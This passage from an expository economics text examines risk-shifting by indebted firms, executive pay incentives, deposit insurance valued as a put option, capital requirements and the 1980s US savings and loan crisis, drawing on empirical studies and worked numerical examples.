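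But short-term debt can also make a gamble more tempting, because the firm needs money before its business has time to recover. In *Do Nonfinancial Firms Use Financial Assets to Risk-Shift?*, Chen and Duchin (2019) describe how Fred Smith, the founder of FedEx, gambled the company's last $5,000 in Las Vegas and won enough to keep it operating for another week. They asked whether other firms did something similar with their financial investments, which managers can change within days and lenders rarely restrict.

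One study examined 122 oil and gas companies around the collapse in oil prices that began in 2014. Companies often report corporate bonds, shares and mortgage-backed securities under the same heading as cash, so the study used the notes to annual reports to separate these riskier holdings from cash and government securities. Among firms with high short-term liabilities, risky financial assets grew by an average of $245 million, or 51 per cent. The increase was concentrated in firms that had little physical property to serve as collateral or had not hedged against a fall in oil prices.

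| Firms with high short-term liabilities | Risky share of financial assets, 2013 | Risky share of financial assets, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21% | 33% |
| Little collateral | 27% | 46% |
| Ample collateral | 16% | 21% |
| No hedge against oil prices | 26% | 45% |

The same firms did not drill riskier wells, which agrees with Gilje's result. Their drilling alone would have suggested that they were becoming more cautious. But their holdings of risky financial assets were modest, at only 4.8 per cent of total assets even in 2016. Other companies were also buying more of these securities for reasons unrelated to distress. According to Ferreira (2023), risky securities grew from 28 per cent of American non-financial firms' financial assets in the early 1990s to more than 40 per cent in 2017, because falling interest rates made them more attractive.

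Chen and Duchin's test does not show that the purchases lowered the value of the firms, either. A fairly priced share is risky without being a bad investment, although buying it with money that lenders expected to find in cash can still harm them. The version of the study published in 2024 has a more cautious title, *Do Nonfinancial Firms Use Financial Assets to Take Risk?*

A firm may also avoid risk well before its lenders become worried. Berg and Heider give an example of an owner with assets of 100 and a debt of 70 that she must renew after one period. She can keep the assets safe or take a gamble with equal odds of gaining or losing 20. Her stake is worth 30 if she plays safe and 50 if she gambles and wins. If she loses, she has assets of 80 and a stake of 10, and her lenders now expect her to gamble again. They charge her for the likely cost of bankruptcy, which reduces her stake to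 5. Gambling therefore gives her 27.5 on average, less than the 30 she gets from playing safe, so she chooses safety.

Berg and Heider found a matching pattern in American and European data from 2010 to 2019, in which firms with moderate debt were about half as risky as firms with very little or a great deal. This is a correlation, and part of it may arise because risky businesses find it hard to borrow. In the hurricane study, the firms in the middle took the most risk, but that study defined the middle differently. Its middle firms were moderately distressed and already in some danger of failing, while a firm with ordinary debts for its industry may be healthy.

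### Managers have more to lose than shareholders

The theory assumes that whoever chooses the projects acts in the owners' interest. In most large companies that person is a manager, who cannot spread her risk as shareholders can. If the company fails, she may lose her job, her reputation and any savings she holds in its shares, so she may turn down a gamble that shareholders would welcome.

Gilje cites two studies by Gormley and Matsa that support this. In one, firms responded to a sudden rise in their liabilities by buying other businesses to diversify. In the other, managers had an incentive to "play it safe" to avoid distress. Such caution protects lenders but can be wasteful, since a manager may give up profitable projects or overpay for a safe acquisition.

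Gilje recognises that managers' fears could also explain some of the caution in the oil companies he studied. They probably don't explain all of it. Managers at every distressed company have jobs to lose, yet the cuts in exploration were largest where banks and short-term lenders had the most influence. Gilje concludes that, for the average firm, bank monitoring and the other reasons for caution outweigh the incentive to shift risk.

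Shareholders who find their managers too timid can pay them partly in stock options, which are call options on the company's shares. Ross (2004), in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness*, proved that no pay schedule makes every manager more willing to take risks. Contrary to common belief, then, stock options may not encourage a manager to take risks, even though risk can raise the value of a call option.

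For example, suppose a manager has no wealth apart from her pay, and an extra dollar matters less to her the richer she is. Specifically, doubling her wealth is exactly as good as halving it is bad. The company's shares trade at 100, and a project would send them to 130 or 70 with equal chance. If she owns one share, the project is worth as much to her as a certain 95, so she mildly dislikes it. Now suppose that instead of the share she holds an option to buy one at 60, which she must use as soon as the result is known. Without the project, the option is worth 40. With it, she ends up with 70 or 10, which is only as good to her as a certain 26, so the option makes her much more cautious than the share did.

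The floor under the option's value doesn't protect her here, because the share price never falls below 60. The option also magnifies her risk, since a 30 per cent move in the shares changes her wealth by 75 per cent. If the option's fixed price were 100, she would get nothing without the project and an even chance of 30 with it, so she would take the project. The effect of options therefore depends on their fixed price, how much other wealth managers have, and how strongly managers dislike losses.

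The effect of stock options on risk-taking is difficult to measure because boards may grant more options at companies that already intend to take risks. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, avoided this problem by studying pay plans that last several years. Many companies hold grants steady under one plan and raise them sharply when the next begins, on a schedule fixed long before. The company's current prospects were therefore unlikely to have caused a jump in options at the start of a new plan. Shue and Townsend estimated that a 10 per cent increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by between 2.8 and 4.2 per cent.

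Theory leaves the answer open, but options do seem to have made the average chief executive bolder. Most of the increase in volatility, though, came from more borrowing rather than riskier projects. That can still hurt existing lenders, who must share the firm's assets with new ones if it fails, but it is not asset substitution in Jensen and Meckling's sense. The estimate also applies to grants of roughly the size companies made at the time, and Ross's argument gives no reason to expect the same result for very different pay packages.

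### Bank executives before 2008

One disputed explanation for the financial crisis of 2008 was that banks had paid their executives in ways that rewarded short-term profits and spared them the later losses. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this on nearly a hundred American banks by comparing chief executives' incentives before the crisis with how their banks performed during it. Banks whose chief executives had been paid more in options, or a larger share of their total pay in cash bonuses, did not perform worse. The chief executives also did not sell their shares before prices collapsed, and they suffered very large losses. Fahlenbrach and Stulz took this as evidence that the executives had not knowingly gambled with their banks.

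Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, disputed the idea that executives' losses showed their pay was not to blame. They calculated that, between 2000 and the collapse of the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in 2008, Bear Stearns's top executives received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and Lehman's received about $1 billion. These sums were considerably larger than the value of the shares they had held at the start of the period. The executives lost a great deal of money at the end but still made a large net gain over the whole period, while shareholders who had kept their shares throughout lost nearly everything.

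The two findings can both be true because they measure different things. Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked mainly at the wealth that chief executives still had in their banks when the crisis came, while Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann also counted what executives had already taken out. Including those earlier gains seems better for judging incentives, because an executive who can turn part of each good year's gains into cash has less to fear from a later disaster, even if much of her fortune is still in the company's shares. But evidence from two failed banks cannot establish that this kind of pay caused the failures, and Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann claimed only that nobody could rule it out.

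Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found some evidence that banks performed worse in the crisis if their chief executives' interests had been closer to those of shareholders. This result is harder to reconcile with the view that better-aligned pay would have made banks safer. It could simply mean that these executives made investments they mistakenly thought were profitable. It is also what one would expect if risk-taking had been good for shareholders, with depositors, other creditors and the government bearing much of the possible loss.

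## Deposit insurance and the value of a bank's future

A bank deposit is a loan to the bank. Under deposit insurance, a government or a common fund promises to repay depositors if the bank cannot. Like any guarantee of a firm's debts, this removes the lenders' reason to charge for risk. An insured depositor gets the same sum back from a reckless bank as from a careful one, so she chooses the bank that pays more interest.

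The insurer could charge riskier banks more, but for most of the twentieth century, insurers in the United States charged every bank the same percentage of its deposits.

### The insurer's side of the option

Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, worked out what deposit insurance is worth. Suppose a bank's only debt is its insured deposits, D, which all fall due on one day, when its assets are worth V. If V is at least D, the bank repays everyone and the insurer pays nothing. If V is smaller, the insurer pays the difference, D − V. The insurer's payment is therefore max(D − V, 0).

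This is the payoff of the put option that the owners of any indebted firm hold against their lenders, with the insurer now in the lenders' place. The Black-Scholes method gives its value today:

P = D × e^(−rT) × N(−d₂) − V₀ × N(−d₁)

The symbols, including d₁ and d₂, mean the same as in the equity formula, except that deposits replace the firm's debt. N(−d₂), which equals 1 − N(d₂), is the chance that the bank fails.

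A hypothetical bank has assets of 100 and deposits of 95 due in one year, and the interest rate is zero. If the volatility of its assets is 5 per cent, d₁ is 1.051 and d₂ is 1.001. The put is worth 95 × 0.1584 − 100 × 0.1467, or about 0.39. At a volatility of 15 per cent, d₁ is 0.417 and d₂ is 0.267, and the put is worth 95 × 0.3948 − 100 × 0.3384, or about 3.67. The assets are still worth 100, but the owners' stake and the insurer's expected bill have each risen by 3.28.

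Uninsured depositors who foresaw the change would have demanded interest of about 0.4 per cent from the safer bank and 4 per cent from the riskier one. Insured depositors accept no interest from either.

A flat premium doesn't correct this, however high it is. Suppose half of all banks have a volatility of 5 per cent and half have 15 per cent, and the insurer charges each of them 2.03, which covers its costs on average. The safer banks pay 2.03 for cover worth 0.39, and the riskier ones pay the same for cover worth 3.67. A safe bank that switches to the riskier assets still gains 3.28, since its premium stays the same. If the safe banks can leave the scheme, they will, and the insurer will have to raise its premium to 3.67 to cover its costs on the banks that remain.

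### What a bank loses by failing

Most insured banks that pay a flat premium take less risk than their regulators allow, although this reasoning implies that they should take as much as they can. One reason is that a bank is usually worth more than its loans minus its deposits. It may have loyal customers, cheap deposits, or a licence in a town where few others can get one. The value of the future profits from these advantages is called franchise value, or charter value, and the bank's owners lose it if the bank fails.

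A bank weighing two portfolios therefore compares the gain in the put with the added chance of losing the franchise. Let F be the franchise value, P the value of the put and q the chance of failure. The bank prefers safety if:

P(risky) − P(safe) < [q(risky) − q(safe)] × F

In the example, the gain in the put is 3.28, and the chance of failure rises from 15.8 to 39.5 per cent, or by 23.6 percentage points. If the franchise is worth 10, the added risk costs the owners 2.4 on average and they take it. If it is worth 20, the cost is 4.7 and they prefer the safer assets. They are indifferent at a franchise value of about 14. (This assumes that the owners lose the whole franchise in a failure and that it is worth the same under either portfolio.)

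Hughes, Mester and Moon credit Marcus with showing in 1984 that a bank with poor prospects maximises its value by exploiting deposit insurance, while a bank with valuable opportunities does so by protecting its charter.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used franchise value to explain why major problems with U.S. federal deposit insurance appeared only in the early 1980s. The insurance had always charged banks a flat rate, yet it seemed to work remarkably well for most of its first fifty years. Keeley hypothesized that limits on competition had made bank charters valuable, so banks' owners had a good deal to lose. As competition increased, charters lost value, and banks responded by holding riskier assets and less capital (the owners' own money in the bank).

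Keeley tested this on 85 large bank holding companies, using data from 1970 to 1986. He measured charter value as the ratio of the market value of a bank's assets to their value in its accounts. The average ratio fell sharply in the 1970s and recovered only partly by the mid-1980s. Lower charter values were associated with greater risk.

The finding fits the theory, but cause and effect could run the other way, since making bad loans both lowers a bank's market value and moves it closer to failure. A bank's share price also includes the value of its put, which is larger for risky banks. That should raise the market value of risky banks and hide the pattern Keeley found, which makes his result look stronger.

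The put was probably also becoming more valuable. Kane and Unal estimated how investors valued large American banks and found signs that federal guarantees became worth much more to the largest of them in the 1980s. They connected this with more volatile interest rates, looser limits on deposit rates and regulators' visible willingness to let insolvent institutions stay open. If the put did become more valuable, banks had more to gain from risk while they also had less to lose from failure, and the competition Keeley described explains only part of the change.

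### Capital requirements and their side effect

The usual remedy is to make owners put more of their own money at risk. A capital requirement sets the minimum share of a bank's assets that its owners must fund. In the example, the owners fund 5 of the 100. The next table shows what happens if they must fund more of the 100 and deposits fund less.

| Owners' money | Deposits | Put at 5% volatility | Put at 15% volatility | Gain from added risk | Franchise value that makes safety worthwhile |
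|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 0.39 | 3.67 | 3.28 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.03 | 2.02 | 1.99 | 8.1 |
| 15 | 85 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 6.3 |

Tripling the owners' stake cuts the gain from risk by 70 per cent. But the table assumes that the capital requirement doesn't change franchise value, and Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) argued in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* that it lowers it. Owners can usually earn more on their money elsewhere than the bank earns on safe loans. Forcing them to keep more of it in the bank reduces the profit they expect each year, so the franchise is worth less and they have less future profit to lose if the bank fails.

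In one model, a bank chooses each year between a prudent asset and a gamble with a lower average return. If the gamble fails, the regulator closes the bank. The bank stays prudent if the extra profit it expects from one year of gambling is no larger than the chance that the gamble fails times the value of all later profits.

In an invented example, prudent loans return 108 for every 100 of deposits. The gamble has an 80 per cent chance of returning 115 and otherwise returns 60, for an average of 104. The owners value a profit due next year at 90 per cent of the same profit today. To begin with, they have none of their own money in the bank.

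If the bank pays depositors 4 per cent, it earns 4 a year by being prudent. The gamble earns 11 if it succeeds, or 8.8 on average, so gambling adds 4.8 this year. But it also carries a 20 per cent chance of losing later profits worth 36, an expected loss of 7.2, so the bank stays prudent. If competition pushes the deposit rate to 6 per cent, the prudent bank earns only 2 a year. Gambling then adds 5.2, and the later profits are worth only 18, so the expected loss falls to 3.6 and the bank gambles. The bank switches to gambling when the deposit rate rises above 5.2 per cent.

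A regulator might try to stop a bank that pays depositors 6 per cent from gambling by requiring its owners to invest 10 of their own money, which could earn 15 per cent elsewhere. The owners would lose that 10 if the gamble failed, so the extra profit from gambling falls from 5.2 to 3.6. But the cost of the capital also cuts the yearly profit from prudence from 2 to 1.3, which reduces the expected loss of later profits from 3.6 to 2.3. The bank still gambles because the extra profit exceeds the expected loss. With these numbers, no capital requirement works as long as depositors receive 6 per cent, because the cost of the capital would use up all the profit from prudent lending before the requirement was high enough to stop the gambling. The requirement works only by making banks unwilling to pay such high rates.

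Hellmann and colleagues concluded that the regulator might as well limit deposit rates directly. A ceiling of 5 per cent would keep the bank in the example prudent even with no capital. They proved that, in their model, some combination of a ceiling and a capital requirement always leaves someone better off, and nobody worse off, than a capital requirement alone. They also found that if owners care enough about the future, requiring more capital makes gambling more tempting, because the reduction in later profits affects their choice more than their larger stake does.

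Competition pushes deposit rates above the level at which banks prefer to stay prudent. A bank that is only just willing to stay prudent would earn more this year on each deposit by gambling, but it holds back because gambling puts its future profits at risk. If it offered slightly more than its rivals, it could attract their depositors and gamble with a larger sum. Every bank has the same incentive, so banks bid rates up.

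Ceilings have a poor record, as the three economists acknowledge. When American law limited deposit rates in the 1960s and 1970s, banks competed for depositors through free toasters, advertising and new branches, and spent some of the profit the ceiling was supposed to protect. Savers in rich countries can also move their money into funds that have no ceiling. The regulator would also have to know what rate to set.

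The case against relying on capital also depends on capital being expensive. Kupiec and O'Brien (1997) found that if banks could issue shares at no cost, narrow banking, in which insured deposits fund only safe assets, would remove the problem without any loss. They concluded that when shares are costly to issue, minimum capital requirements can still work, but the best design is much harder to find. So the side effect Hellmann and colleagues describe is a reason to set capital requirements carefully, and perhaps to add other rules, but hardly a reason to drop them.

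### States with insurance and states without it

American states experimented with deposit insurance long before the federal government did. Thies and Gerlowski (1989), in *Deposit Insurance*, trace the first scheme to a safety fund that New York set up in 1829. Eleven bank failures in three years had exhausted the fund by 1842. The state's bank examiner blamed "reckless banking" in every case. Officers and directors of the City Bank of Buffalo, the first to fail, had borrowed heavily from it to speculate in shares and property.

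Eight more states created guaranty funds between 1908 and 1917, beginning with Oklahoma. Oklahoma's largest bank, the Columbia Bank and Trust Company, increased its deposits from $365,000 to $2.8 million in less than a year. It lent the money to property and oil speculators, some of them its own officers, and failed in September 1909. As losses rose, the funds charged their members more and the sounder banks left. In Texas, the number of participating banks fell from 896 to 34 in two years. All eight funds failed in the 1920s.

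The 1920s were terrible years for farm banks everywhere, so the failure of the funds does not show that insurance made matters worse. The FDIC, which has insured American bank deposits since the 1930s, said in 1956 that it was easy to blame the insurance too much. It pointed out that some neighbouring states without funds had higher failure rates. Thies and Gerlowski replied that the FDIC had been selective in choosing which neighbouring states to compare.

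The study compared state banks across the country from 1921 to 1929, allowing for region, year and how urban each state was. Guaranty funds raised the yearly failure rate of banks by 0.7 percentage points, and the share of deposits in failing banks by 1.9 points. The same test showed no reliable effect on national banks, which operated in the same states but could not join the funds. This is a sensible check, because a local farm slump should have hurt both kinds of bank, but it isn't conclusive. National banks differed in other ways, and many sound state banks had become national ones to escape the premiums. The estimate for bank failures is also only weakly significant, and the article appeared in the journal of the Cato Institute, a think tank generally opposed to government intervention.

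*Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2019) revisits these state schemes and compares insured and uninsured banks more closely. It finds strong evidence that insurance increased risk by removing the strict discipline that depositors imposed on uninsured banks. During the farm boom of the First World War, insured banks competed aggressively for the deposits of uninsured banks nearby. When crop prices fell after the war, the insured systems suffered especially heavy losses. Insurance therefore did more than let a few managers be reckless, because it also moved money out of banks that depositors monitored and into banks that no one did.

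More recent evidence is similar. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, examined 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely. The effect was stronger where coverage was more generous, where legal and supervisory institutions were weak, and, as Hellmann and colleagues' model would suggest, where governments had freed interest rates. But countries do not adopt insurance at random, and a government may adopt it because it already fears for its banks.

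### Runs, supervision and the price of cover

The case for deposit insurance is that it prevents runs, which can destroy a bank that has taken no unusual risks. Suppose a bank owes depositors 95 and has loans that will bring in 100 if it holds them until borrowers repay, but only 70 if it sells them this week. The bank can pay everyone if depositors wait, but if enough of them demand their money at once, it must sell its loans at a loss, and those at the back of the queue get nothing. Each depositor therefore has reason to rush to the bank if she expects others to. A credible promise to repay her removes that reason, and if no run occurs, the promise costs the insurer nothing.

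Insurance can therefore reduce runs while increasing bad lending. A count of all banking crises combines the two effects, which is why *Banking Instability and Deposit Insurance* separates instability that begins with a run from other kinds. Small depositors may not provide much discipline even without insurance. Examining a bank takes work, and one depositor's effort benefits all the others, so most will leave it to someone else. Hellmann and colleagues observe that crises have occurred in countries with and without formal insurance, and in their model banks still had the incentive to gamble when depositors were uninsured.

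The net effect then depends on what replaces the depositors' vigilance. The cross-country results suggest that insurance does much less harm where supervisors are competent, and Merton's framework shows why. If an examiner can close a bank while its assets still cover its deposits, the put is worth almost nothing, however volatile those assets are. The put becomes very valuable if she arrives late or leaves an insolvent bank open, as American regulators did with hundreds of savings and loans in the 1980s.

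The insurer can also charge riskier banks more. Congress ordered the FDIC to do so in 1991, and the FDIC replaced its flat rate with risk-based premiums in 1993. The change had little effect from 1996 to 2006, because the law barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalised, well-run banks while its fund was above a target level, so most banks paid no premium.

Today the FDIC charges each bank a percentage of its assets minus its tangible equity, which is roughly what it has borrowed. The percentage depends on examiners' ratings and on financial measures such as capital, loan quality and earnings. For large banks, it also depends on how well they would withstand stress and how much their failure would cost the fund. Under the schedule that took effect in January 2023, established small banks pay between 2.5 and 32 cents a year for every $100, and large banks can pay up to 42 cents. A 2014 European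 Union directive also bases banks' contributions on both their risk and their insured deposits.

These premiums rise steeply with measured risk, but they stay far below the fair premium under Merton's formula for a bank that took large risks. In the example with deposits of 95, the fair premium rises from 41 cents to $3.86 per $100 of deposits when volatility goes from 5 to 15 per cent. The highest rate on the American schedule would barely cover the bank at 5 per cent. Most real banks are safer than either example, and supervisors can step in before the year ends, so the schedule is not necessarily too low for the typical bank. But a bank that could raise its volatility from 5 to 15 per cent without an examiner stopping it would pay for only a small part of the extra insurance. After an expensive failure, the FDIC can raise its rates or impose a special charge, which the surviving banks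 pay.

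## The savings and loan crisis: gambling and looting

American savings and loan associations, often called thrifts, took savings deposits and lent the money to home buyers. In the 1980s the federal government let hundreds of insolvent thrifts stay open with their deposits still insured. The episode is a standard example of gambling for resurrection, in which the owners of an insolvent firm take large risks because only a large gain can save their stake. Some owners instead took what money they could out of their thrifts and left them to fail.

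### How the thrifts became insolvent

A typical thrift lent at a fixed rate for up to thirty years, using deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice. This was profitable as long as depositors accepted less interest than borrowers paid. Interest rates rose sharply between 1979 and 1981, taking the rate on new thirty-year mortgages above 18 per cent. Thrifts then had to pay far more for deposits while still collecting the old rates on their loans. Before 1979, few thrifts outside California could legally offer adjustable-rate mortgages.

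The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* reports that about 4,000 federally insured thrifts held assets of $604 billion and earned $781 million in 1980. They lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. By the end of 1982, 415 of them were insolvent on their own books if goodwill and other intangible assets are excluded.

The true position was worse, because a thrift could keep an old mortgage on its books at the full amount owed. A $100,000 loan paying 8 per cent might have sold for only $80,000 when new loans paid much more. Benston, Carhill and Olasov (1991), in *The Failure and Survival of Thrifts*, cite the economist Edward Kane's estimate that about two-thirds of thrifts were insolvent at market prices by the end of 1982, with a combined shortfall of perhaps $109 billion. They warn that such estimates may be too high, since many people expected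 interest rates to fall again.

Reckless owners had little to do with these early losses. Most thrifts were mutuals, which have depositors but no shareholders, and they had made the kind of loan the government wanted them to make.

### Forbearance and looser rules

The thrifts' insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), could not afford to close the insolvent ones. It held $6.3 billion in reserves at the end of 1982, while a national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. Officials hoped that lower interest rates would solve the problem, and the Reagan administration opposed spending cash on it. The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, therefore let insolvent thrifts stay open, a policy called forbearance.

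The Bank Board also made insolvency harder to see. It cut the required net worth from 5 per cent of insured deposits to 3 per cent, and let thrifts spread a loss on the sale of old mortgages over ten years. New accounting rules allowed thrifts to report profits by taking over insolvent rivals. Suppose the rival's only asset was the $100,000 mortgage now worth $80,000, and it owed depositors $100,000. The buyer recorded the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill, which it could write off over forty years at $500 a year. It could also count the $20,000 discount on the mortgage as income over about ten years, or $2,000 a year. The merger therefore added $1,500 a year to reported profits for the first decade.

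Congress meanwhile gave thrifts more freedom. A 1980 law raised deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account and began to phase out the ceilings on deposit rates. That law and another in 1982 together let federally chartered thrifts lend developers the full appraised value of a project. Some states went further. From 1983, California let the thrifts it chartered invest without limit in real estate. The Bank Board also stopped requiring federally chartered thrifts with shareholders to have at least 400 of them, so a single developer could now own one. Under the rules for new thrifts, an owner who put in $2 million could build up $1.3 billion in assets by the end of the first year.

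Supervision was weak throughout. In 1984 the Bank Board paid its examiners $24,775 on average, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC, and thrifts often hired away the experienced ones. When the Bank Board's Southwest office moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, examinations in the region fell by a third.

### Why an insolvent thrift gambles

A thrift has assets worth 90 and insured deposits of 100. If the regulator closes it today, the insurer pays 10 and the owners get nothing. If the thrift stays open and holds safe mortgages, the result is the same, leaving interest aside.

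Suppose the owners can put the 90 into a property development that has a 20 per cent chance of returning 120 and otherwise returns 60. The development returns 72 on average, a loss of 18. But the owners receive 20 if it succeeds, or 4 on average, and they have nothing to lose if it fails. The insurer's expected bill rises from 10 to 32.

A solvent thrift would turn down the same gamble. With assets of 110 and deposits of 100, its owners have a safe stake of 10. Gambling all the assets would give them a 20 per cent chance of ending up with 46.7, worth only 9.3 on average. They would also risk its franchise value, most of which an insolvent thrift has already lost.

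Ordinary companies in this position usually run out of cash because lenders stop lending to them. Insured depositors have no reason to stop, and a thrift that offers them slightly more interest can attract as much new money as it wants. Suppose the development fails and the thrift has assets of 60 against deposits of 100. Its assets would have to gain 67 per cent to make it solvent. If it first takes in another 100 of deposits, it has assets of 160 and owes 200, so a gain of 25 per cent is enough. Growth makes recovery look easier, but a loss of 25 per cent would now double the thrift's shortfall, from 40 to 80.

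Forbearance gives the owners time to gamble. It also lets them try again after a loss, when the next gamble has to be larger. A regulator who closed the thrift at the start would have limited the loss to 10.

### Growth, collapse and the final cost

Thrifts grew fast once the rules changed. Their total assets rose 56 per cent between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice the growth at banks. Regulators issued nearly 500 new charters between 1980 and 1986. Mortgages fell from 78 per cent of thrifts' assets in 1981 to 56 per cent in 1986, as thrifts bought everything from junk bonds (the bonds of companies with poor credit ratings) to ski resorts and windmill farms. The FDIC thinks loans to buy and develop land were probably the main cause of failures after 1982, and that they mattered more than the exotic investments.

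Some of the fastest-growing thrifts were in Texas. Empire Savings and Loan, in Mesquite, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983. Empire and other Texas thrifts paid about one percentage point more than banks for large deposits. These deposits made up more than 90 per cent of Empire's liabilities when it failed in March 1984. Healthy institutions then had to pay more to keep their depositors, and by 1987 even well-capitalised Texas banks and thrifts were paying a "Texas premium" of half a percentage point or more.

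Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and property prices in the Southwest followed. By the end of that year the FSLIC was insolvent. Congress let it borrow a further $10.8 billion in 1987, which was far too little. In 1988 the FSLIC dealt with 222 thrifts, mostly by giving out promissory notes, guarantees and tax advantages instead of cash, which made the rescues more expensive. In 1989 Congress abolished the Bank Board and the FSLIC, and set up the Resolution Trust Corporation to close or sell failed thrifts with public money.

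Official estimates of the cost differ mainly because they cover different failures and expenses. The $25 billion estimate is for closing the thrifts that were already insolvent in early 1983. In 1991 the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of dealing with the thrifts that failed between 1980 and 1990 at $127 billion in 1990 dollars. The General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government, reached $160 billion in 1996 by including later failures and indirect costs such as tax breaks. Taxpayers paid $132 billion of that, and the industry paid the rest. In *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, the FDIC economists Curry and Shibut (2000) lowered that total to $153 billion and the taxpayers' share to $124 billion, once most of the failed thrifts' assets had been sold.

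### Did shareholders gain from the added risk?

If deposit insurance rewards gambling, shares in a weak thrift should rise when it moves into riskier assets. Elijah Brewer tested this in 1992, using data from 1981 to 1987 on 63 thrifts and their holding companies. *Ex ante risk and ex post collapse of S&Ls in the 1980s*, by Brewer and Mondschean, summarises the results. Brewer ranked the thrifts by their risk of failure, based on the level and volatility of their share returns, and compared the riskiest 40 per cent with the safest 40 per cent. Share prices in the risky group rose when a thrift moved from home mortgages into commercial property, land development or business and consumer loans. He found no reliable effect in the safe group.

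Comparing the two groups helps test whether investors simply thought the new loans were good business. If they did, shares in the safer thrifts should have risen too. The two groups held fairly similar assets in 1987, when commercial property loans made up 13 per cent of assets at the risky thrifts and 9 per cent at the safe ones. But the risky thrifts already had much less capital in 1984.

A second study, of 75 thrifts from 1987 to 1989, tested whether people recognised the risks at the time. Depositors with more than $100,000 in an account were not fully insured, and they demanded higher interest from thrifts with more junk bonds and land development loans. They did so even before junk bond prices fell in 1989, so the danger was visible at the time. Yet when thrifts with little capital bought more junk bonds, their share prices rose, which did not happen at better-capitalised thrifts.

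The theory of risk-shifting predicts these results, and they are hard to explain as incompetence. However, they cover only thrifts with traded shares. They show that shareholders stood to gain from risk, but not how many thrifts took it or how much it cost.

### Thrifts with and without shareholders

Mutual thrifts offer another test. Their managers cannot sell shares after a successful gamble and may lose their jobs after a failed one, so they should have less reason to gamble. In *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (1997), Esty found that thrifts with shareholders made riskier investments than mutuals between 1982 and 1988, according to Sharma's *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* (2022). Mutuals that converted to shareholder ownership took more risk afterwards.

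The conversions are better evidence than a comparison between different thrifts, because they show the same thrift before and after the change. But a thrift might have converted because it already planned to take more risk, so the evidence is not conclusive. By 1986 thrifts with shareholders controlled 64 per cent of the industry's assets.

Benston and colleagues found a similar difference among thrifts in the Southeast. After allowing for financial condition, mutuals held 8 to 13 percentage points less of their assets in commercial property, business and consumer loans, and other investments outside ordinary home lending. A smaller share of their mortgages was also overdue. Having no shareholders made mutuals more cautious about new risks, but they had still lost more than other thrifts from the rise in interest rates, because they held more of the old fixed-rate loans.

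Sharma used a 1989 change in how regulators handled failed thrifts to test whether expecting a rescue had encouraged risk. Until then, the FSLIC had often given failed thrifts money to stay open, which left shareholders with at least part of their stake. There were 158 such rescues in 1988, three in 1989 and none afterwards, because the Resolution Trust Corporation could only close or sell a failed thrift. The end of rescues threatened shareholders much more than it threatened the depositors who owned mutuals, whose deposits were still insured.

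Sharma therefore compared how the two kinds of thrift changed after 1989. Relative to mutuals, thrifts with shareholders moved into securities, which are fairly safe, and away from loans on apartment buildings, which are riskier. If they had responded as mutuals did, they would have made about $3.6 billion of business and apartment loans instead of $1.1 billion, and held almost no securities instead of $4.5 billion.

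The new law also tightened capital requirements in 1989, and the comparison removes the effect of that change only if it was similar for both groups. Thrifts with shareholders also slightly increased their construction lending, one of the riskiest kinds. The shift was small for an industry with assets of more than $1.2 trillion. It is good evidence that rescues affected the incentive to take risks, but it cannot account for a loss of $160 billion.

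### What happened in the Southeast

The strongest evidence against a large role for gambling comes from Benston and colleagues. They followed 517 thrifts in the Southeast from the end of 1984 and estimated the market value of each thrift's assets and debts instead of relying on its books. Market value matters because a thrift's owners respond to what it is really worth. The thrifts' combined net worth was $5.8 billion by their books but minus $2.3 billion at market values. Most of the $8.1 billion difference came from the rise in interest rates.

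Insolvent thrifts grew more slowly than the others, both before and after 1984, whereas they should have grown faster if they were gambling. Of the 220 that were insolvent at the end of 1984, 170 were still open in March 1990, and more than three-quarters of those had become solvent at some point because interest rates fell. The weakest thrifts were also the most exposed to interest rates, so one could say they had gambled and won, but many had probably just kept the mortgages they already owned.

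The researchers then looked at 72 thrifts that failed between 1985 and early 1990. Only 22 had been solvent at the end of 1984, and these had moved rapidly into commercial property and other newly permitted assets. The researchers concluded that such assets caused at most 30 per cent of the failures, and perhaps far fewer, because some of the 22 may already have been insolvent. Fourteen of the 22 were also new, chartered after 1979.

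This shows that most insolvent thrifts did not behave like the one in the numerical example, but it doesn't show that gambling caused only small losses. A count of failures gives a small thrift the same weight as a huge one, and one of the insolvent thrifts that later failed had grown from $4 billion in assets to $10 billion. A thrift that was insolvent in 1984 because of interest rates could also have made its losses much worse before it closed. Weaker thrifts did put somewhat more money into the riskier assets. In 1986, thrifts held about $68 more of these assets for each $100 less of net worth, though the researchers considered the effect small. The Southeast also did not include Texas, whose thrifts accounted for 62 per cent of the industry's losses at the end of 1987.

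### Owners who did not need the gamble to pay

Akerlof and Romer (1993) argued in *Looting* that the owners of the worst thrifts were looting them rather than gambling. Unlike a gambler, who hopes his bad bet will win, a looter doesn't care whether the thrift's investments ever pay off, because he takes out more than the thrift is worth and leaves the insurer with its debts.

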